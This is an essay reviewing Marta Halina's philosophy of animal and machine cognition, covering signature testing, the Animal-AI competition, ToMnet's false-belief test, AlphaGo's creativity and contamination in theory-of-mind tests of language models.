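Neither problem weakens her main argument much, because she isn't recommending UAL as the right explanation. If anything, UAL's flexibility supports her argument, since it makes UAL as hard to reject as the behaviour-reading hypothesis.

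### What errors can reveal

In her 2022 paper, Halina advises researchers to stop calling associative learning a null hypothesis, to consider more hypotheses and to study more than success. She accepts that evidence of UAL in rooks' evolutionary relatives may be a reason to prefer UAL to causal reasoning as an explanation of rooks' behavior. But those are only two of the possible hypotheses. Seed's team suggested another, that Guillem might understand that solid objects block each other without understanding gravity. Young children seem to have one of these kinds of knowledge without the other.

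Halina takes her advice about errors from *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, by Taylor, Bastos and colleagues. Signature testing means identifying a cognitive process by its pattern of errors, biases and limits as well as its successes. Mistakes can be more informative than successes because a problem often has only one solution but many possible mistakes.

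Two hypothetical birds each get 40 trials with a trap tube. In 30 trials a black disc marks the trap, and in the other 10 it marks the safe side. The first bird always moves the food away from the disc. The second can predict where the food will fall, but it pays attention only half the time and guesses otherwise, so on average it gets 75% of trials right wherever the disc is.

| | Correct when the disc marks the trap (of 30) | Correct when the disc marks the safe side (of 10) | Total correct (of 40) |
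|---|---|---|---|
| Bird that avoids the disc | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Bird that predicts the fall but often guesses | about 22.5 | about 7.5 | about 30 |

The two birds have the same total score, but their errors show that they are doing different things. The errors also suggest the next experiment, which is to have the disc mark the safe side every time. The first bird would then score zero, while the second would still get about three-quarters right.

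Inferring a mechanism from errors is risky. Animals that share a mechanism should make similar errors, but animals with different mechanisms could make them too. When psychologists gave adult humans the trap-tube task, the adults' performance looked more like rule-following than causal reasoning. Presumably they all knew that unsupported objects fall, but they didn't always use this knowledge. An animal that makes the same errors might also have knowledge it didn't use.

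### Instinct, association and intelligence

Halina discusses this result in a draft called *Kinds of Intelligence*, where she suggests that a learned rule may sometimes be the smarter choice. She criticizes what she calls the "Standard View", the view that intelligent animals adapt to new situations by imagining, planning and reasoning about causes, while other animals are rigid because they rely on instinct and association.

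The digger wasp is the favourite example of rigid behaviour. While a wasp was inside checking her burrow, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre took the paralysed cricket she had left at the entrance and moved it a few inches away. The wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, she did this forty times and never learned. But Fabre also reported that some wasps of the same species didn't repeat the check, and later observers found that the wasps eventually adapted, sometimes after only a few trials.

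Innate tendencies can also support flexible behaviour. In one experiment, researchers showed newly hatched ducklings a pair of objects that were either the same or different in shape or colour. The ducklings later preferred pairs of unfamiliar objects that had the relation they had first seen. Imprinting, a textbook instinct, had apparently made them sensitive to an abstract relation.

Association isn't necessarily simple either. The philosopher Mike Dacey points out that associative models are simple because they leave out most details of how a mechanism works, so the mechanism itself may still be complex. A study led by the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman found that differences in people's associative learning helped predict their general intelligence, even after accounting for working memory and processing speed.

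These findings undermine the idea that an animal is unintelligent if it uses association. They don't show that association and causal reasoning are the same, and Halina doesn't say that they are. She would keep "intelligence" as a loose umbrella term and have researchers compare specific abilities, without assuming that more of an ability is always better. For example, one woman who can recall almost every day of her life describes this as exhausting, and forgetting seems to help people generalise.

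### Animal experiments for AI agents

In 2019 Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Halina announced the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that would test AI agents for specific abilities using tasks from animal experiments. The competition and Halina's 2022 paper both reflect the idea that success on a single familiar task is weak evidence of an ability.

The competition took place in the simulated arena described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019). The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side. The agent is a sphere one unit wide that can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. It receives an image from a single camera and information about its own speed. Green and yellow spheres serve as food. If the agent touches a red sphere or a red patch of floor, it loses points and the trial ends. It also loses a little reward at every time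 step, which discourages it from wandering. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable boxes, and can turn off the lights.

The agent can't pick anything up, but its simple body removes some complications. A later environment, *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), gives the agent limbs.

Real animals can already move around and want food when an experiment begins, whereas an AI agent has to learn both. Entrants could therefore train their agents with any arrangement of the objects, but they never saw the tests. According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, they got only category names, brief descriptions and their scores in each category, which made it harder to train an agent for the specific tests.

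Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*. There were 300 tasks with three variations each, making 900 tests in twelve categories. Among other things, agents had to take detours around barriers, remember which arms of a maze they had visited, wait for a better reward and keep track of food that had gone out of sight. The tool-use tests included versions of the trap tube. The last two categories changed the colours of objects or turned the lights off.

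Sixty teams worked on the problem for four months, mostly with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. For comparison, Crosby's team wrote a simple agent that used the colours of the pixels on its left and right to move towards food and away from danger. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in some of the categories. The middle column covers the entries that beat the simple agent overall.

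| Category | Simple agent | Average of better entries | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Numerosity (choosing the larger amount) | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The simple agent can't count and doesn't understand gravity, yet it passed about 41% of the tests in each category. A similar score from a trained agent is therefore poor evidence that it can count or understands gravity. The detour and object-permanence tests are more informative, because heading for visible food never worked in them.

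Failures could also mislead, because an agent might fail a gravity test for reasons unrelated to its grasp of gravity. The trained agents did worse on average in these tests than the simple one. Crosby's team watched the trained agents and found that many didn't recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because most of the food in training had been on the ground.

### Children and language models in the arena

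Konstantinos Voudouris, a psychologist at Cambridge, led the first comparison with people. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's agents on 40 of the tasks. The children averaged 61% of the maximum possible points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food and choosing between rewards, the two easiest of ten levels. The children did significantly better on the other eight. At least six children solved each task, though tool use was hard for both groups.

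The children and the agents faced somewhat different conditions. The children had twice as long for each task and could learn as they went along, while the agents received their own speed directly as data. Children's scores also seemed to depend more on experience with video games than on age.

Overall scores can hide differences in what agents can do. The two best agents, "Trrrrr" and "ironbar", had come first and second in the competition, and their overall scores here differed by less than 0.2%. But Trrrrr did well at choosing between a green sphere and a red one, while ironbar did badly. Ironbar waited for a larger reward in a task where Trrrrr didn't, and solved two tasks with ramps that Trrrrr failed, even though Trrrrr's designer had given it extra reward in training for moving upwards. The competitors kept the details of their agents private, so these differences can't be traced to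 particular mechanisms.

Voudouris's team suspected that the agents relied on shortcuts, such as colours, that happened to work in training. Their best evidence is that the agents did much worse on a simple food-finding task when the surroundings had odd colours (p < 0.0001). Their argument that the agents were also confused by their starting position relative to a fence is less convincing. Performance on one fence task differed significantly from performance on an earlier detour task (p = 0.031), while the difference for the other fence task was just short of significance (p = 0.054). Those two results are nearly the same, and they don't show that the fence tasks differed from each other.

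The study's introduction links shortcuts with associative learning and contrasts both with cognitive ability. In a paper that came out a day later, Halina argues against treating associative learning and cognitive ability as the only two options. However, the study leaves open whether the contrast is sound, and its comparison of ironbar and Trrrrr takes a similar approach to signature testing.

Signature testing needs many small variations on each task, and researchers now have them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), which Halina co-wrote, describes a newer version of the arena with buttons and food dispensers. Its library includes more than 12,000 object-permanence tasks and more than 5,000 about what objects can be used for. The original 900 tests are public, so they have lost the advantage of secrecy.

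Matteo Mecattaf and Ben Slater led the first test of large language models in the arena, reported in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024). Halina was not an author of the paper. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 40 tasks that the children had played. The models received an image and replied with short commands, to turn 90 degrees or move ten units, for example. They could also write down their reasoning. Each model tried each task three times, making 12 attempts per level.

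The models passed some tests on the first two levels and very few after that. The children did better on every level, and no model beat the ten best competition agents on any level. The team then showed the models a worked example of a simple task and retested them on the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on two levels and Gemini got worse on two, but each level had 12 attempts, so a single pass changes the score by about eight percentage points.

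*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2025) reported that the leading models of the time performed near chance on several classic animal tests outside the arena. Much newer models have since replaced those in this study and the one above, so neither set of scores shows what current systems can do.

Mecattaf and Slater's team report that a model often lined itself up almost correctly with the food, went slightly past it and had to turn back. Because it got a new image only after finishing a set of commands, a model that turned all the way round could miss food that had been beside it. It was also limited to 30 sets of commands per task, while the children had no such limit. The team concluded that the models may lack the physical common sense that children have, but errors like these could equally come from clumsy controls. They proposed training models on simple navigation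 first, so that later failures would be better evidence about reasoning.

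## When psychological terms fit machines

Better experiments might one day show that an AI agent reliably keeps track of food it can no longer see. Researchers would then have to decide whether to say it "understands" objects or use a more modest word. Henry Shevlin and Halina, both philosophers at the Leverhulme Centre, give advice about this choice in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019).

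They sort psychological terms into three classes. "Memory" and "reinforcement" have narrow technical meanings in computing, which few people will confuse with the psychological ones. "Learning" and "behavior" are broad enough to apply to machines without much argument. They call "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind" rich psychological concepts, because cognitive scientists have argued about them for decades. The sorting is rough, since even "memory" can be used in a psychological sense, as in the question of whether a machine has episodic memory.

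They give three reasons to be careful with the rich concepts, one of which is scientific confusion. Psychologists still disagree about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and they have developed demanding controls for testing it. If AI researchers use the term for any system that passes a standard test, the two fields will mean different things by it.

Another reason is that these words carry moral and legal weight. Calling a program an "intrinsically motivated agent" suggests that it has desires and perhaps responsibilities. Policymakers and journalists often can't tell when a researcher means something narrower, and this confusion could lead to moral panics, bad laws and disappointed funders.

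Finally, a familiar word can obscure how machines differ from people. The image-recognition systems of 2019 needed far more examples than a person does, coped badly with cartoons and made absurd mistakes when someone altered a picture in specific ways. They also beat people at reading some medical images. "Perception" suggests a human mix of strengths and weaknesses, so Shevlin and Halina propose coining new concepts for machines, much as psychologists coined "implicit bias". These concepts might also suit octopuses or social insects. The idea is appealing, but they don't coin any concepts themselves, and a separate vocabulary could make it harder to compare machines with animals.

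Engineers can look inside a machine, but Shevlin and Halina think this advantage is smaller than it looks. Engineers can read every number in a neural network without knowing what the numbers do. Even an engineer who knew exactly how a program uses what someone saw to predict what that person will do might still not know whether to call the process "theory of mind". Psychologists don't agree on which processes make up theory of mind in adult humans, and they still detect it mainly through behaviour.

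### A false-belief test on a grid

Their main example is ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained to predict what other AI agents would do (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). One part of ToMnet summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, another summarises what it has done in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make predictions.

The agents moved around small grids with walls and coloured objects. In the main version, each agent could see only a 5 × 5 square centred on itself. It had to reach a star first and then its favourite object. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would instantly swap places. ToMnet could see the whole grid, so it always saw the swap, but the agent saw it only if it happened within its 5 × 5 square.

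This allowed the team to build a version of the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts something down and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. On the grid, an agent passed its favourite object on the way to the star, and the object was then swapped to a new location. If the star was within two squares of the object, the agent saw the swap and became much less likely to turn back. If the star was further away, the agent missed the swap and headed for the object's old location. ToMnet predicted both patterns, though it wrongly predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

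Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet without any swaps, and its predictions had the same overall pattern. This suggests that ToMnet had not simply learned how agents react to swaps. *ToMnet-N*, a replication in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), apparently did succeed mostly in that way, by recognising patterns from training data of which about 10% involved false beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded from their own results that a theory of mind can arise just from watching competent agents.

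Shevlin and Halina admire the work but disagree with that conclusion. They say psychologists would describe ToMnet as reading behaviour, and they take it as the first demonstration that behaviour reading alone is enough to pass a traditional test.

This is hard to reconcile with Halina's defence of the ape experiments. A mindreader, as she defined it there, needs only an internal variable that tracks another's mental state, and ToMnet seems to have one. She and Bausman also argued in 2018 that nobody should assume behaviour reading just because no one has ruled it out.

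The best way to reconcile the two positions is by the variety of situations involved. Halina's case for chimpanzees rested on the range they handled, from turned heads to opaque tunnels. ToMnet's agents had no heads or eyes, and whether an agent could see a swap depended only on how far away it was, so a rule about distance would have been enough.

That explanation works for the main version of the experiment, but Rabinowitz's team also trained ToMnet on agents with different fields of view. An agent with a 9 × 9 view could see an object three squares away, while one with a 5 × 5 view could not, so a rule based on a single distance would not work for both. ToMnet had to infer from each agent's past behaviour how far that agent could see. A sceptic can call this a more complicated behavioural rule, but Halina doesn't accept the same objection about apes.

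So the lack of variety is a good reason to withhold judgement about ToMnet, but not to conclude that it only reads behaviour. Knowing how ToMnet was trained doesn't settle the matter either. It learned from behaviour alone, except in a later version that also learned from the agents' reports of where they thought objects were. But Halina says that every mindreader has to start from what it can observe. A more informative experiment would give the agents several obstacles to vision, such as walls and darkness, and check whether ToMnet treats these obstacles alike.

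### Betty the crow and AlphaGo

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, using moves that professionals described as creative. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) asks whether AlphaGo was creative by the standards that psychologists apply to animals.

Those standards come from research on insight, in which an animal suddenly produces a complete solution without trial and error. In one experiment, a raven had to reach food hanging from a long string. After a few pecks, it pulled up a length of string, stood on the slack and pulled again. It got the food in about thirty movements, without a mistake.

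Psychologists often explain such feats by two capacities. One is mental scenario building, or trying out actions in the mind before acting. The other is domain-general understanding, or knowing about properties, such as weight and rigidity, that matter in many problems. For instance, someone who has to fix a candle to a wall may realise that a box of tacks could also serve as a shelf.

Betty, a New Caledonian crow in Oxford, seemed to have both. In a study published in 2002, she needed a hooked wire to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the hook, Betty bent a straight wire into a new one. She had never handled wire before, and researchers thought she might understand how hooks work. But she sometimes bent a wire and then tried to use the wrong end. In 2016 biologists reported that wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools naturally, so Betty may have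 been following an inherited routine, though possibly a fairly flexible one. A spectacular success can mislead researchers when they don't know what tendencies the animal already had.

AlphaGo's designers, by contrast, know how it works. A Go player has around 250 possible moves at each turn, so no program can check every line of play. AlphaGo narrows the search with two neural networks. The "policy network" learned from 160,000 human games, and then from millions of games against earlier versions of itself, which moves are promising. The "value network" estimates who will win from a given position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to simulate how the game might continue. At each step it examines the move with the highest score:

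score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move's simulations so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is the number of simulations from this position, and c sets how much the search explores. The table compares two hypothetical moves, with c set to 1.

| | P | n | Q | Score |
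|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A after 25 simulations | 0.8 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Move B after 25 simulations | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Move A after 100 simulations | 0.8 | 39 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Move B after 100 simulations | 0.2 | 61 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

After 25 simulations, Move B looks worse on both counts, but the search examines it next because it has had so few simulations. Those next simulations go well, so the search keeps returning to B. AlphaGo then plays the move with the most visits, which is B. It uses the number of visits because a few unusual results can distort an average.

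Halina concludes that AlphaGo meets the first criterion because it can test a move without committing to it and can discover good moves that training hadn't led it to favor.

One objection is that AlphaGo didn't develop this ability itself. Carchidi (2022), in *Do submarines swim?*, draws on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to make a similar point about a later version, AlphaGo Zero. Its designers said it started from a blank slate, but they had built in the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. This objection doesn't seem decisive, since evolution may have built the ability to simulate into crows. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows whether anything in a crow's head resembles a tree search. By the standard of the 2019 paper, knowing AlphaGo's design can't show that "mental scenario building" is the right term. Halina mostly makes the safer claim that the search is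 analogous to mental scenario building.

AlphaGo fails the second criterion. In Tibetan Go, a player gets extra points for occupying all four corners. A human player can adjust to this in minutes, but AlphaGo can't, because its inputs and training cover only the standard game on a 19 × 19 board. Its successor AlphaZero can master chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go, but it has to train separately for each and can't use what it learned in one game to play another.

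### Whether AlphaGo transformed Go

Despite this failure, Halina credits AlphaGo with "transformational creativity", the philosopher Margaret Boden's term for changing how people think about a problem rather than finding something new within the existing way of thinking. Go players had relied on proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat". AlphaGo played repeatedly on the second line and won. Halina suggests that such proverbs help people learn but also make them rigid, and that AlphaGo avoided this rigidity because it had tested its moves in millions of games.

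Boden's own test for originality makes this claim harder to defend. In a passage quoted in *Creativity identified with transformation*, she says that a merely novel idea comes from the same generative rules as familiar ideas, while a truly original one can't. AlphaGo's moves were all legal, and its usual search produced them. Halina could reply that the relevant rules are the players' habits of thought, which AlphaGo's moves did break. But AlphaGo never had those habits, so it had nothing of its own to transform. It seems more accurate to say that AlphaGo transformed how people play Go.

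Boden thought computers could model transformational creativity, as she writes in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). But she also held that "real" creativity requires qualities such as autonomy, emotion and consciousness. *Creativity and AI* criticises this requirement as anthropocentric.

Halina judged that AlphaGo fell short because its inputs and training covered only standard Go. Many newer AI systems aren't limited to one game, and her reason doesn't apply to a language model that can process text on almost any subject.

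If such a model solves a mathematical problem that nobody had solved before, it can't have copied the solution from its training text. But the solution alone doesn't show that the model has domain-general understanding, because many processes could produce a single success, as they could have produced Betty's. Researchers would need to test the model on altered versions of the problem.

### Tests that language models may have read

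Most tests of theory of mind lack that assurance. Psychologists have published false-belief stories since the 1980s, so a language model's training data may include the stories, answers and explanations. This is known as contamination.

Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write new stories, to avoid testing models on ones they had seen in training. In some, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the character thinks is inside. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. But a new story can still follow a pattern the model has seen in training. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, often still answered as if the label had fooled the character.

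Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe another way tests can lose their value, which they call "training away". Companies may train a model on published test items, so that it passes them without any change in how it works in general. Altered stories can also be a poor test, because they can be tricky for reasons unrelated to other minds.

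Checks for contamination help only a little. *MuSeToM* (2026), which builds a test on two older collections of stories, asked models to produce examples from the collections and to continue stories from their first sentences. It found no sign of direct contamination in the sampled stories but concedes that it can't be ruled out. A model could also learn how such stories usually end without being able to recite any of them.

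Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement arises because some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. For example, a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal notices a mark on itself, without recognising anything.

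Games can test mentalization without stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play repeated games against computer opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents used strategies at three levels of sophistication. The team replaced the three choices with the letters J, Q and Z because models have biases about the usual words. GPT-5 beat the human average by a wide margin, and it did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

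However, the models received a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds.

To find out how the players chose, the team fitted several mathematical models to their choices. The best fit for GPT-5 was a model in which a player reasons about what the opponent will do, possibly at several levels. This is better evidence than a score, but as Bausman and Halina had warned, the best available model may still be a bad one. In the study's other game, for example, players chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect them. The best-fitting model for GPT-4.1, without special prompting, was simple reinforcement learning. Simulations of that model produced the choice to work 59% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 had chosen to work about 5% of the time.

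The logical problem also applies here. A player could learn that the employer inspects more often after a run of shirking and use this to win without representing what the employer believes.

A model's errors might reveal more than its correct answers. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that most tests record only whether a model is right. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that a mistaken person will look there. Checking for the same bias in a language model would be a form of signature testing, though a model could have picked up the bias from human writing.

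Researchers can also look inside some models. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces how language models keep what a character believes apart from what is true. It also reports that Trott and colleagues tested 41 models with publicly available weights and found larger ones more sensitive to what characters would know. Studies like these can show that a model distinguishes belief from reality, but as Shevlin and Halina argued, that leaves open whether the process counts as theory of mind.

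Insisting on a human process may be a mistake. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière (2026) use "mechanistic chauvinism" to mean dismissing a machine's strategy as incompetent merely because it differs from the human one. They also describe "auxiliary oversight", or missing an ability because something else got in the way. Clumsy controls may have hidden language models' abilities in this way in the Animal-AI arena. On their view, an unfamiliar way of computing answers wouldn't show that a model lacks theory of mind.

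This gives some reason to doubt the proposal to coin new terms. A new word could describe what a machine does more accurately, but it could also be a polite way of denying the machine an ability it has. Shevlin has since co-written *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a critique of arguments that try to debunk the idea of minds in language models. Halina did not co-write it, so it isn't evidence of her views on the subject.
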